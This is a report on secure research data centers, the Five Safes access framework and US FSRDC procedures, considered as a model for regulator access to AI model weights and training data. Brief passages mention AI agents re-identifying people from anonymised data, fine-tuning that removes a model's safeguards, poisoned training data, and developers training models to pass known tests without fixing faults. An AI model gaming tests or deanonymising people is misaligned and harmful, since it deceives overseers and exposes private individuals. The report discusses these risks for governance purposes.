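# Secure research data centers, the Five Safes, and regulator access to AI model weights and training data

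## What is a controlled research environment, and what does it offer an AI regulator?

A controlled research environment is a facility or computer system in which outsiders can analyse sensitive material but cannot take it away. Statistical agencies and health bodies run such environments for records about people and businesses, such as census forms, tax files and hospital histories. An approved researcher travels to the site or logs in from elsewhere, runs an analysis, and leaves with only a table or a regression result that staff have checked. The United States has a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which numbered 37 in February 2026 according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. In Britain such a facility is usually called a trusted research environment.

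Controlled research environments exist because outsiders sometimes have good reason to study material that its holder cannot safely hand over. An economist studying what happens to people's pay after a factory closes needs individual workers' pay records, which the agency holding them has promised to keep confidential. An AI regulator is in a similar position. It may want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer trained the model on material it had no right to use. Much of the best evidence is on the developer's computers, and a leaked copy could do irreversible harm.

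### Why deleting names does not make records anonymous

Statisticians use the term "microdata" for records about individual people, households or firms, as opposed to totals and averages. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) called records "de-identified" when names and addresses had been deleted to make them safe, and warned against confusing them with anonymous data.

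One of Sweeney's examples is a table of twelve patients that lists race, date of birth, sex, ZIP code and medical problem, but no names. Six of the patients are black, six are white, and five are women, but only one is a white woman. A neighbour who knows only her race, her sex and that she is in the table can find her row and learn her exact date of birth and that she has hypertension. Sweeney calls a combination of attributes that can single someone out, as race and sex do here, a quasi-identifier.

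The same thing works for a whole city. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital records in circulation at the time often omitted names but included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone could join the two files on those three fields. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. Most combinations therefore matched no one, and many of the rest matched one person. Using 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of the US population. With county in place of ZIP code, the share fell to 18%.

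Sweeney's best-known match was William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* recounts how she found his medical information using a voter list and his date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Some specialists in disclosure control reply that such a match proves little, because a released file usually covers only part of the population, and a record that fits Weld might belong to someone else with the same details.

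*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) answers that objection by calculating how likely a match is to be correct. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of characteristics, and n the size of the population. The chance that nobody else shares the combination is then (1 − p) raised to the power n − 1. If three people share it, a match is right one time in three, and averaging over the possible numbers of people gives the chance that a given match is correct. Because p is hard to estimate for rare combinations from a small sample, the paper uses a statistical model of how characteristics go together. For Weld, the model gave a 58% chance that he was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. The sceptics therefore had a point about Weld, but a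 small one, since the figure would have been 99.8% if the hospital file had also listed his number of children. The model estimated that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified from fifteen demographic characteristics, and research files often have many more fields than that.

The skill needed to carry out such matches long gave some protection in practice, but AI agents are eroding it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a classic attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an agent two of a subscriber's ratings, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and about half the scores off by a star, and asked it to find that subscriber among 1,000, without writing a matching algorithm for it. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from general instructions in plain English, succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0%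 to 60.2% for the original attack's purpose-built algorithm, depending on its settings. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the algorithm, at 53.3%. A pool of 1,000 is small.

In March 2026 the *Guardian* newspaper found a UK Biobank volunteer's hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of one major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank is a research database with genetic and health details on half a million people. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), wrote to participants that this was no failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had chosen to give the newspaper those facts. But Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, a 2026 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, argued that the match demonstrated that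 such records are often unique. Their argument is stronger. The volunteer's consent means the newspaper did not wrong her, but it has no bearing on whether an employer or a former husband, who would know the same facts, could have found her diagnoses without asking.

### Publish, send or invite

If removing names is not enough, a holder of microdata has three options left. It can publish a reduced version (a public use file), send a copy under contract (a licensed file), or bring the analyst to the data (a data enclave). The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) recommends that statistical offices consider all three.

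Publishing the data is the easiest option for everyone, but all the protection then has to come from making the data less detailed and less accurate. Staff delete variables, merge categories and alter values until nobody in the file is recognisable. *Microdata access*, a guide from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, says the resulting files are "not very useful for scientific purposes" and that people very often use them for training or testing.

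A copy sent under contract can keep more detail. The researcher signs an agreement and works on their own premises, and the holder accepts some remaining risk of identification. UK Biobank worked this way from 2012. Collins calls it the only feasible method at the time, and it served many scientists. The contracts forbade researchers from sharing the data outside their own systems, but some did so by accident when they posted code online with pieces of the data attached. A contract gives the holder someone to blame for such a leak and perhaps makes researchers more careful, but the holder has no physical means of preventing one. Each new user also adds another place from which the data can leak.

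The controlled environment belongs to the remaining option, in which the file can be close to the original. Eurostat, for example, removes names and other direct identifiers from its "secure use files" but applies no further protection. The analyst may work in a room at the statistical office or connect to its servers from a university. Under a stricter arrangement, called remote execution, the analyst never sees a record. They send in a program, and the office runs it and returns the results it has cleared. In every version, a person or software checks the output before it leaves the environment.

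UK Biobank has moved from sending researchers copies of its data to having them work with it on an online platform, which it opened in 2021 and considered good enough for most users by 2024. With a few exceptions, new data now go only to that platform. Collins says that researchers must delete their old copies as their current projects end, the last of them in early 2027. The move reduces risk, but the reduction depends on thousands of people deleting files that UK Biobank cannot see.

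### What an AI developer has to protect

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes an AI model as consisting of code and weights. The code is comparatively short and sets out a long series of multiplications and additions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers to multiply by, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out more or less random. During training, a computer runs through an enormous quantity of text, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. The trained model's abilities are stored in the weights.

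They are also just a file. Anyone who copies it, and has the code and enough computing power, can run the model without the developer's knowledge. A competitor would get for free what the developer spent a fortune to produce. The public is at risk because the developer loses control over how the model is used. A developer that offers its model as an online service can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection either. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which researchers almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further, on a small number of harmful examples. Once the thief passes the file on, nobody can recall it. Kembery and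 colleagues make the same point about models that developers release on purpose.

Model weights differ from microdata in how much has to leak before it causes harm. A single leaked row from a hospital file can seriously harm the person it describes, but a single weight is a meaningless number, and Casper and colleagues think that even a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk. The harm comes from losing all the weights, or enough of them to rebuild the full set.

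Training data is closer to what statistical agencies are used to handling. It is the text, images and other material the model learned from, much of it from the internet. Regulators have several reasons to inspect it. Outside researchers who examined widely used public training sets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor may need the data to check whether someone has planted material in it to corrupt the model, or whether the developer used copyrighted works lawfully.

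Each of those reasons is also a reason for the developer to resist. How the developer chooses and prepares the data is a trade secret. If the data includes copyrighted books, transferring it creates another copy of them, and perhaps evidence for a lawsuit. Text from the internet also contains personal information about many people, and deleting their names would do little to protect them, just as it did little to protect Governor Weld. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew, summarised each person's posts, and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with a search engine then correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and was right nine times out of ten when it offered a name. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge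 that these users were easier to find than most because they had linked their forum accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. Even so, it is hard to see how a developer could remove enough identifying details from billions of pages to hand them over safely.

Someone who holds a model's weights may also hold some of the personal data it was trained on. Models memorise some of their training data, and Ko and colleagues cite research on attacks that recover it from a finished model.

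### Examination and custody

A controlled research environment would let a regulator examine a model's weights or training data while the developer keeps them. The regulator could instead ask for custody, which means holding a copy and being responsible for its security.

Holding a copy of a model's weights adds little, in principle, to the types of test a regulator can run. Casper and colleagues distinguish full white-box access, where an auditor has the weights and can see every internal calculation, from a restricted form in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. In their comparison, the restricted form permits every type of test that full access does, including searching for inputs that break the model, studying its internal representations, and fine-tuning it to bring out hidden abilities. However, they also say that nobody yet knows how to build a remote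 connection that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once, and they suggest on-site work at the developer's premises as another route.

Having its own copy of a model would make a regulator independent of the developer. The regulator could test the model without revealing what it was testing for. This is useful because a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault, a risk Casper and colleagues raise about tests that look only at a model's answers. The regulator would also still have the model after the developer had replaced or deleted it, and could test it again if an accident came to light two years later or somebody invented a better test. It could repeat a disputed test as often as it liked, or let a second team try, without asking the developer's permission.

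A regulator that holds its own copy of a model's weights takes on considerable risk and expense. The copy is another target for thieves, and if ten countries each insist on having their own, there are eleven places to attack instead of one. UK Biobank had the same problem, with far more copies but much less at stake in each. The regulator would be liable for a leak, and it might be impossible to establish whether the regulator's copy or the developer's had leaked. Holding the training data would also mean holding other people's copyrighted works and personal information. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and running it requires a cluster of specialised chips and engineers who know how to use them. The regulator would also need to keep up as new models arrived.

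Statistical agencies designed research data centers to guard against misuse by visiting researchers. A regulator using one to examine an AI developer would also need protection against interference by the host. A census bureau has little to gain or lose from whether an economist finds that wages rose or fell, but an AI developer has a large stake in what a regulator finds. If the developer also runs the room and the computers and checks what leaves, it controls its own examination.

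Statisticians have a framework for deciding on access, the Five Safes, in which they assess the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs separately. The question here is whether such controls could let a regulator learn what it needs from a developer's weights and training data while the developer keeps both, and whether the regulator would have good reason to believe the results.

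## How do the Five Safes guide a decision about access?

Staff at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) devised the Five Safes in 2003 to explain a new research facility to the office's board. The facility opened in January 2004 and let academics analyse confidential business surveys on the office's own servers. Felix Ritchie, an economist who worked on the facility, explained in *Access to business microdata in the UK* (2005) that nobody could make company records anonymous without destroying almost all the information in them. The office therefore had to protect the records in other ways, and it named four: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs.

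"Safe data" was added to the framework in 2007 or 2008 so that it could describe everything ONS released, including files that anyone could download. The addition was of little use for the research facility itself. Ritchie (2008), in *Secure access to confidential microdata*, included it for completeness and noted that the facility's planners always assumed the data were unsafe. The name "Five Safes" came from an unknown New Zealander's web search in 2013. By then the framework had spread well beyond ONS, and it has since shaped legislation, including the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 and a South Australian law of 2016.

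The framework was meant to settle a practical dispute between professions. Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'* (2017), describes how each group steers discussions about access towards its own expertise. Statisticians want to talk about protecting the data, IT staff want to specify the computers first, and the people who collected the data worry about who will use it and why. Each answer seems to depend on the others, so a meeting can keep returning to the same questions without settling them. The groups may also disagree about how far to trust researchers. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton point out in *Five Safes* (2016) that people who anonymise a file assume users cannot be trusted to protect it, while people who ask users to sign a confidentiality agreement assume that they can.

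### The five questions

Under safe projects, the custodian decides whether the proposed use is appropriate, considering law, ethics and public benefit. The weakest control is to let anyone use the data for anything. Recording users' names and addresses is slightly stronger, because the custodian can then trace them if something goes wrong. Under the strongest controls, experts read a written justification and question the applicant. The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee, which runs a controlled environment for Scottish health records, requires approval from an ethics committee, the health service's research office and a data guardian, according to Ward and Cole in *The Five Safes*. When a custodian turns down a good project, the public loses the research, and Desai and colleagues cite an argument that public bodies rarely count that loss.

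Safe people concerns whether researchers will follow the rules. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from researchers who find a rule inconvenient and ignore it. Threats of prosecution do little to prevent either, especially as Desai and colleagues knew of no statistical office that had ever prosecuted a researcher. ONS used to take on visiting researchers under one-pound contracts. After a breach, it could have reclaimed the pound or started a criminal case, but neither threat was believable. It replaced these with contracts that also bind the researcher's institution, which can discipline its own staff. Compulsory training is a strong control if it comes with a penalty that researchers take seriously, such as losing access or funding, whereas a licence that users click through without reading is a weak one. Seniority is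 no substitute for these controls, and data professionals suspect, without hard evidence, that senior researchers are if anything less reliable.

The setting is the place and the equipment. It is weak if the researcher keeps the file on an ordinary laptop, and strong if the file stays on a server with no email or internet connection, from which only staff can release results. A strict rule does not always make a good setting. Desai and colleagues recall a project whose researchers had to destroy every copy of a file when they finished, including backups. Because the server was backed up every night, they had to upload the file each working day and remove it before the backup, which gave them a chance to make a mistake every day.

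For safe data, the custodian considers how easily someone could identify a person or firm from the records themselves. One common measure is k-anonymity. If k is 10, at least ten records share every combination of identifying characteristics, so someone who finds a matching record has at most a one-in-ten chance of having the right person. Desai and colleagues suggest that k might be 10 for the safest files, with every categorical variable treated as identifying, and 3 for a licensed file, with only age, sex and detailed geography counted. The measure is partly subjective because somebody has to guess which characteristics an attacker will know. Counting only those three would have missed the operation that helped the *Guardian* find a UK Biobank volunteer's records.

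Safe outputs covers the results that come out of the research. An honest and competent researcher can still publish a table in which one cell describes a single company. Sending guidance with the data is a weak control because it relies on the user to read it. A strong control is for staff to check every result before they release it.

### Separate questions, one verdict

A group discussing one of the five questions is supposed to assume that the other four can be dealt with. Desai and colleagues give the example of a committee deciding whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology. They argue that the committee should assume a suitable facility exists and answer yes or no, however tempting it is to reply that it depends on the facility, because the choice of computer has no bearing on whether the research is right in principle. Finding the facility is left to others. If there is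 none, the proposal fails on settings, and nobody has to reconsider the ethics.

The final decision has to consider all five together, because the controls affect one another. A clumsy computer system makes mistakes more likely, and a good one is less effective if its users are untrained. Considering the controls together can also reveal a better remedy. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recall that one group of statisticians found risks in the results that remote systems release and proposed restricting them. Ritchie thought the main problem was the researchers using the systems, and that controls on people might work better.

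The framework's defenders have not always been consistent about whether its dimensions are independent. Desai and colleagues state as a principle that they are, whereas Green and Ritchie criticise another writer for assuming so. The two statements are compatible if the first is about discussion and the second about risk. People can usefully discuss training and computers in separate meetings, but the chance of a leak depends on how the two work together.

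### One survey, three releases

Suppose a statistical office has a survey of employees that records each person's name, address, occupation and pay. It could publish the survey, license copies of it, or let researchers use it in a controlled environment. Green and Ritchie give controls for three such releases of a single dataset, and the table applies them to this survey.

| | Public file | Licensed copy | Controlled environment |
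|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Online application | Application reviewed by a person |
| People | None | Licence terms | Compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Online guidance | Isolated system |
| Outputs | None | None | Staff review every result |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Much detail removed, such as most geography | Only names and other direct identifiers removed |

The public file has to be safe no matter who uses it. With the licensed copy, the office expects users to be honest but occasionally careless, so it might give each employee's region but not the town. In the controlled environment, it can include the town, exact occupation and exact pay because all the other controls are stricter. *Using the Five Safes*, a page on the framework's website, describes data in such an environment as potentially very "unsafe" even though the overall use is safe.

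These versions can exist side by side. ONS releases its Quarterly Labour Force Survey by almost every route it has, from public tables to its secure laboratory. A public file is expensive to prepare, but extra users then cost nothing. In a controlled environment, the office has to pay for reading each application, training each researcher and checking each result.

Some people would fill in the table differently. In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) rate control over a public file as very high for outputs and low for data, because they treat the published file as an output. The label doesn't change how well the file is protected, but two offices that label it differently could easily misunderstand each other when they compare ratings.

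### Why the statistical controls come last

Ritchie calls projects, people and settings managerial controls, and data and outputs statistical controls. The framework does not formally rank them, but he recommends settling the managerial controls first. One practical reason is that the office can judge how much detail to leave in a file only when it knows who wants the file, what for, and where they will use it.

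His other reason is that altering the data defeats the purpose of giving access. If the office removes everyone's town from the data, no researcher can compare towns, however trustworthy they are. A training course or a secure server takes money and time but leaves the data intact. Desai and colleagues go further, saying that none of the other controls limits the research people can do. That isn't quite right, because refusing a project or blocking a result also limits research. But their practical advice still holds. They advise reducing the detail in the data only as much as is still necessary once the other controls are in place. Sometimes this isn't possible because the level of detail is already fixed, and the other controls have to be chosen to suit it.

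Many statistical offices had started with anonymisation and given little thought to anything else. One data owner objected to a paper called "Safe use, not safe data" because the owner believed data must always be safe. That principle would rule out controlled environments.

### The case against the framework

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, attacked the Five Safes while Australia was preparing to write the framework into federal law. They object to the word "safe" because only deleted data are perfectly safe, and a custodian can be sure of safe people only by letting nobody in. Otherwise safety is a matter of degree, and the framework does not say how to measure it or how much is enough. An organisation can therefore adopt the Five Safes and declare its data safe even when they have no real protection against re-identification.

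Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, because the framework treats safety as a matter of degree. But Culnane and colleagues had anticipated that reply, and they doubt that different organisations could apply such a scale consistently. Green and Ritchie's own experience partly supports this doubt. They mention a UK government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

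The better defence of the Five Safes is that an objective score would be spurious. The ethics of a project and the security of a server have no common unit. The controls interact in ways that nobody can measure, and moving from a licensed copy to a secure facility changes the kind of risk as well as the amount. Even estimates of re-identification risk depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. People also behave differently depending on how the system treats them. These are strong reasons not to add five scores together, but much weaker reasons not to measure the parts that can be measured. An office can test whether its staff catch tables that would reveal confidential information, or whether an outsider can break into its server, but the framework doesn't require either test.

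Culnane and colleagues also complain that custodians assess risk only once, at approval. They contrast this with cryptography, where specialists rate a key as secure against a certain kind of attacker until a certain date. Over time, attackers gain better tools and new datasets that they could match with an old release. In 2026, Ko and colleagues used an AI agent to match film ratings to Netflix subscribers, an option nobody had in 2020.

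Others have proposed extra safes for this, including "safe lifecycle" for changes over time and "safe response" for accidents. Green and Ritchie reply that the existing five can cover both, since a competent plan already addresses breaches and what happens to the data when a project ends. That is true, but a custodian can answer all five questions on the day of approval and never return to them. After reports that UK Biobank data had appeared in listings on commercial websites overseas, Inoue (2026) argued in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* for continuous oversight in addition to initial approval. Such oversight is much easier in a controlled environment, where the custodian can withdraw a researcher's access at any time.

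Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework gives no preference to strong technical measures. The leading example is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that one person's presence in the data makes only a small, mathematically limited difference to what anyone sees. The US Census Bureau adopted it for its 2020 census. Under the Five Safes, a custodian can use differential privacy or a weaker method such as k-anonymity and call the result safe data either way. Culnane and colleagues think a custodian who publishes totals with differential privacy doesn't need the framework.

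Bailie and Gong answer that differential privacy deals only with parts of the data and output questions. It cannot show that a project is ethical or stop an approved researcher from photographing records on a screen. They are right that it cannot replace the whole framework, but the original complaint still holds for the data and output questions, where some methods come with proofs and others have failed under attack. Green and Ritchie themselves call the framework "an empty structure, by design", so a custodian will need other guidance to decide which method is good enough.

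The most serious objection to the Five Safes, made by Culnane and colleagues, is that an untrustworthy researcher can undermine all the other protections. Defenders say that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, but the same person describes the project, uses the system and writes the output. Intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting their staff, and some of those staff still betray them. Motives change after approval, and curiosity about a neighbour may be enough to prompt misuse if nobody is likely to notice. Remote systems are particularly exposed because a user at home can capture what is on the screen.

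Defenders of the Five Safes see the controls as overlapping layers of protection. Ritchie wrote in 2008 that controls on projects, people and settings guard against deliberate misuse, while those on settings and outputs guard against accidental release. Ward and Cole compare the controls to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has gaps but something that gets through one should meet another.

The Swiss cheese model describes accidents well. If a tired researcher produces a table with a cell that covers only one company, the table still has to get past a checker, who has no reason to make the same mistake. The house of cards is a better description of the risk from a dishonest insider, who can find a way through each layer in turn. Ritchie conceded much of this in 2005, writing that a researcher can always remember something and that no practical method of checking will stop one who is determined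 to smuggle results out. A secure setting still limits how much a dishonest person can take, since memorising a few companies' figures is far less harmful than copying the whole survey.

The evidence that most breaches are mistakes comes from academic users, who usually have little to gain from a stranger's record. It also covers only the breaches that somebody noticed, and a researcher who memorises a competitor's sales figures leaves no trace in the logs.

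### What the framework leaves out

Bailie and Gong defend the framework differently, by connecting it to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information does not violate privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. Patients expect a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, for example, but not to their employer. Each flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions on which it passes, known as the transmission principle.

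Research access usually involves two such flows. Detailed data go from the custodian to the researchers, and then results go from the researchers or custodian to the public. In Bailie and Gong's mapping, "people" are the recipients of the first flow, "data" covers that flow's subjects and type of information, and "outputs" covers the type of information in the second flow. "Projects" and "settings" belong to the transmission principle, since they determine what the researchers may do with the data and where.

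The mapping is inexact. The Five Safes do not distinguish between results that the custodian releases and results that researchers release on their own. They treat all results as going to the general public, although a researcher might show them only to a business group. And because the custodian carries out the assessment, it never has to consider whether it is itself fit to control access, which would be a serious gap if the custodian were an AI developer under investigation.

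Bailie and Gong also suggest that their approach avoids the problem of adding up five kinds of risk. The custodian could ask whether a release is socially and legally appropriate, and use surveys and interviews to find out what the public accepts. This would give its decisions a better basis than habit or expert opinion alone. However, a release that everyone considers appropriate can still leak information, so the approach does not answer Culnane and colleagues' criticism.

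Contextual integrity helps explain why, when judging safe projects, practitioners often let a project of great public value go ahead with weaker controls elsewhere. Bailie and Gong observe that this is not a sound way to assess risk, because a valuable project is no less likely to leak data than a pointless one. It makes sense only as a judgement about whether the benefit justifies the risk.

Ritchie and Tava, in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?* (2020), had already proposed separating safe projects from the other four. They were struck that most of the concerns raised in the public consultation on Australia's data-sharing law were about purpose: who decides what is in the public interest, and what stops someone from reusing data obtained for something else. In their view, safe projects is about whether the use is worth allowing at all. Safe people, settings and outputs are about carrying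 out that decision, and the level of detail in the data follows from the other four. Other writers hold that a project without an ethical purpose should not go ahead, however good the security.

Ritchie and Tava are right to separate projects from the other four Safes, but a committee that approves an epidemiology study "in principle" must stay involved, because it has decided that the study is worth some risk without knowing how much. If the only available facility is poor, the committee, not the IT staff, should decide whether the study is worth that much risk.

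## How does a US Federal Statistical Research Data Center work?

A Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC) is a secure room, usually on a university campus or inside a Federal Reserve Bank, where approved researchers analyse confidential federal records. The records stay on servers at the Census Bureau's computer center in Bowie, Maryland, and researchers see them through terminals. For its own data, the Bureau decides who may use the room, which records each person can see and which results researchers can take out.

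The network grew out of the Center for Economic Studies, which the Bureau opened in 1982. According to the Bureau's *About Center for Economic Studies*, the office was meant to bring together databases on businesses, link each firm's records over time and make them available to researchers. At first, outsiders had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters near Washington to use them. In *Expanding Access to Census Data*, McGuckin, Pakes and colleagues proposed a pilot center at the Bureau's regional office in Boston, and the center opened in 1994. It moved to the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2002 and now has more than 150 active researchers, according to the Bureau's *Boston* page. The network has since grown to 37 centers.

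The Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* page, from November 2025, lists seven agencies that supply records directly. They include the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the National Center for Health Statistics and the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Others, such as the Social Security Administration, make data available without being partners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is not among the seven, although the Census Bureau's handbook for researchers still has instructions for projects that use Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

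The host institutions pay to build, equip and run the rooms. They recover the money through fees from nearby universities that have joined a consortium or from individual researchers. Some agencies charge extra for their data.

### Getting a project approved

Suppose an economist wants to know what happens to workers' pay after a factory closes. In its *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the Census Bureau asks her to first contact the administrator of her local center, who will probably want a two- or three-page outline. She and the administrator discuss whether the project is feasible and what the Bureau would gain from it, and usually go through several drafts. The center's executive director also has to agree to host her.

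She then applies through the Standard Application Process, a website that serves all 16 of the main federal statistical agencies and units. Congress called for it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. Her application lists every dataset and year she needs and explains why public data could not answer her question. It also gives the equations she plans to estimate and describes the results she hopes to take out of the center, so that reviewers can spot problems early. For example, if she wants separate figures for each industry in each county, some of them may describe only two or three firms.

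At least two subject specialists read the proposal, and other staff check it for policy problems, disclosure risk and data availability. The Bureau allows up to twelve weeks for this review. Most of the seven criteria in its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* are unsurprising, such as a statistical purpose and a feasible method, but the last requires the project to support the Bureau's ability to maintain public trust. The Bureau warns that it might not approve research on sensitive topics, tells applicants not to make specific policy recommendations, and bans any data that would reveal people's party affiliation. These rules protect a statistical agency from political controversy, but they also give it wide discretion to refuse research that it would find awkward.

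### Why the research has to benefit the Bureau

The law allows only sworn staff to see individual census records, so outside researchers get access as "temporary staff", whom the Census Bureau may take on to assist with its work. Because the economist's legal role is to help the Bureau, her own interest in factory closures is not enough. She has to show that the main purpose of her project is likely to benefit the Bureau's programs in at least one of thirteen listed ways.

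Most proposals include the eleventh benefit, producing new estimates that describe the population. The economist's business records probably contain federal tax information, so the IRS also has to review her proposal, and she needs at least two benefits. The second is often a check on the data. Some earlier projects compared the Bureau's register of businesses with outside records of mergers and acquisitions, investigated disagreements between them, and reported to Bureau staff. She could do something similar with reports of factory closures.

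The arrangement works because the Bureau wants researchers' help. Experts who use its records for demanding work find errors that routine checks miss. But access is at the Bureau's discretion. *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), its guide for people working in the centers, stresses that nobody has a right to an appointment. An AI regulator could not work on those terms, because it would have to persuade each developer that inspection was in the developer's interest.

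The handbook mentions a more promising case, in which the Bureau may use the same oath to swear in someone whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau's own activities.

### Special Sworn Status

After the Bureau approves her project, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status, under which she faces the same penalties for disclosure as a Census Bureau employee. She gives her fingerprints, lists her past addresses, jobs and foreign travel, and attends an interview. The Bureau advises allowing at least three to four months. She doesn't have to be a US citizen, but she must have lived in the country for three of the past five years and belong to a US institution. She can't work on the project from abroad, and the Bureau suspends her status if she works outside the country for three months or more.

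The oath of confidentiality lasts for life, but the researcher has to renew her status and repeat the training every year. Everyone takes the course on tax information, even people whose projects don't use any, because they might see some by accident in the room.

### Inside the room

The economist enters with a badge issued by the Census Bureau. Except in an emergency, she may not let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and colleagues who have forgotten their badges. The Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent department, watches the room through security cameras and inspects it from time to time. The host institution installs intrusion alarms.

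The researcher works at a "thin client", a computer with no hard drive. It shows her what the server in Bowie sends and passes back her typing and mouse movements. She has no internet connection, so she can't download anything, as the Bureau explains in *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Laptops and USB drives are forbidden, and the server logs what she does. Otherwise the work is fairly ordinary, and she uses standard statistical software such as Stata, R and Python.

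These measures make it very hard to remove a dataset, but they do much less to stop someone from removing a page. The room has a printer, which puts a warning across every sheet. Researchers can make handwritten notes but must leave them in the room. They may also keep a phone with them if they don't call, text or go online, so they may well have a camera within reach of the screen. Keeping printouts and photographs in the room depends on the researcher's honesty and the chance that someone will notice.

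The economist can't load files herself. If she has her own survey of laid-off workers, she sends it to the Bureau, whose staff add it to her project. Specialists replace names and Social Security numbers with a code, the Protected Identification Key, so that she can link the survey to the Bureau's records on the same people without seeing who they are. The Bureau will not fully match an outside list to its own data, because that would reveal who is in the data. She also may not keep the public version of a survey alongside the confidential one, because comparing the two could show how the Bureau disguised the public file.

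The researcher may use the records only for the project the Bureau approved, and casual browsing is illegal. A new line of research needs permission, which the Bureau rarely gives and never more than twice per project. Until the Bureau clears a result, she can't discuss it outside the secure environment, even with a co-author who has taken the same oath. She can't even say whether pay went up or down. Co-authors at different centers can message each other through a program inside the project's workspace.

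### Taking results out

When the economist has results for a paper, she puts them in a special folder with a memo and a count of the people or firms behind each estimate. The local administrator and a disclosure officer check them, and riskier requests go to a review board. The Bureau then emails her the approved files. It recommends allowing at least six weeks and does not speed up reviews to meet conference deadlines.

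Before the project closes, she must give the Bureau at least one working paper, at least one technical report and a final statement of how the research benefited the Bureau. The Bureau withholds her last results until it receives that statement. The technical report must describe the work from the original files to the findings in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. It can include figures that the Bureau has not cleared for release, because it stays in the secure system, where only authorised staff and researchers can read it.

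The Bureau keeps a project's files on the server for two years and then moves them to backup tape. If a journal's referees ask for more analysis, the researcher can apply to have the project reopened. Researchers therefore get some of the benefit of holding a copy without having custody of the files, but they need the Bureau's permission each time. A regulator in a dispute with a developer would want a guaranteed right to reopen its project.

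### Working from home

Some researchers can now do this work at home. The Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* (April 2025) still requires newcomers to begin their first project in a center, but they can then apply to use a single room in their home. The administrator inspects the room by video at least once a year, and a researcher who moves house loses access until the Bureau approves the new room. The rules ban phones, tablets and other computers from the room. This is stricter than the rule in the centers, perhaps because nobody supervises the researcher at home. An annual inspection can't show whether someone photographs the screen at other times.

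Remote access also requires every dataset in a project to be eligible, and agencies differ in what they allow. In April 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis permitted remote work, while the National Center for Health Statistics did not.

The Census Bureau's pages conflict on whether data containing tax information can be accessed remotely. The April 2025 rules made most census data eligible, even when mixed with tax records. The application page, revised in June 2026, allows remote access only for Census Bureau projects that use no tax information. If the newer page is correct, the economist studying factory closures will have to keep travelling to the center.

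### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Census Bureau employees help draft proposals, review them, load data and check results, so the network is vulnerable to staff cuts. Newsday reported that the bureau lost at least 15% of its staff in 2025. In *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*, Crosby and Pierson (2026) of the American Statistical Association found that all 13 federal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025, and that six had lost at least a third. The Social Security Administration's former research and statistics office had lost nearly 70%, which could directly affect the centers because the agency has to approve any project that uses its records.

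Crosby and Pierson add that change slowed in 2026 and that several agencies have begun hiring again. In February 2026, the Bureau's handbook still listed both directors of the FSRDC program as "acting".

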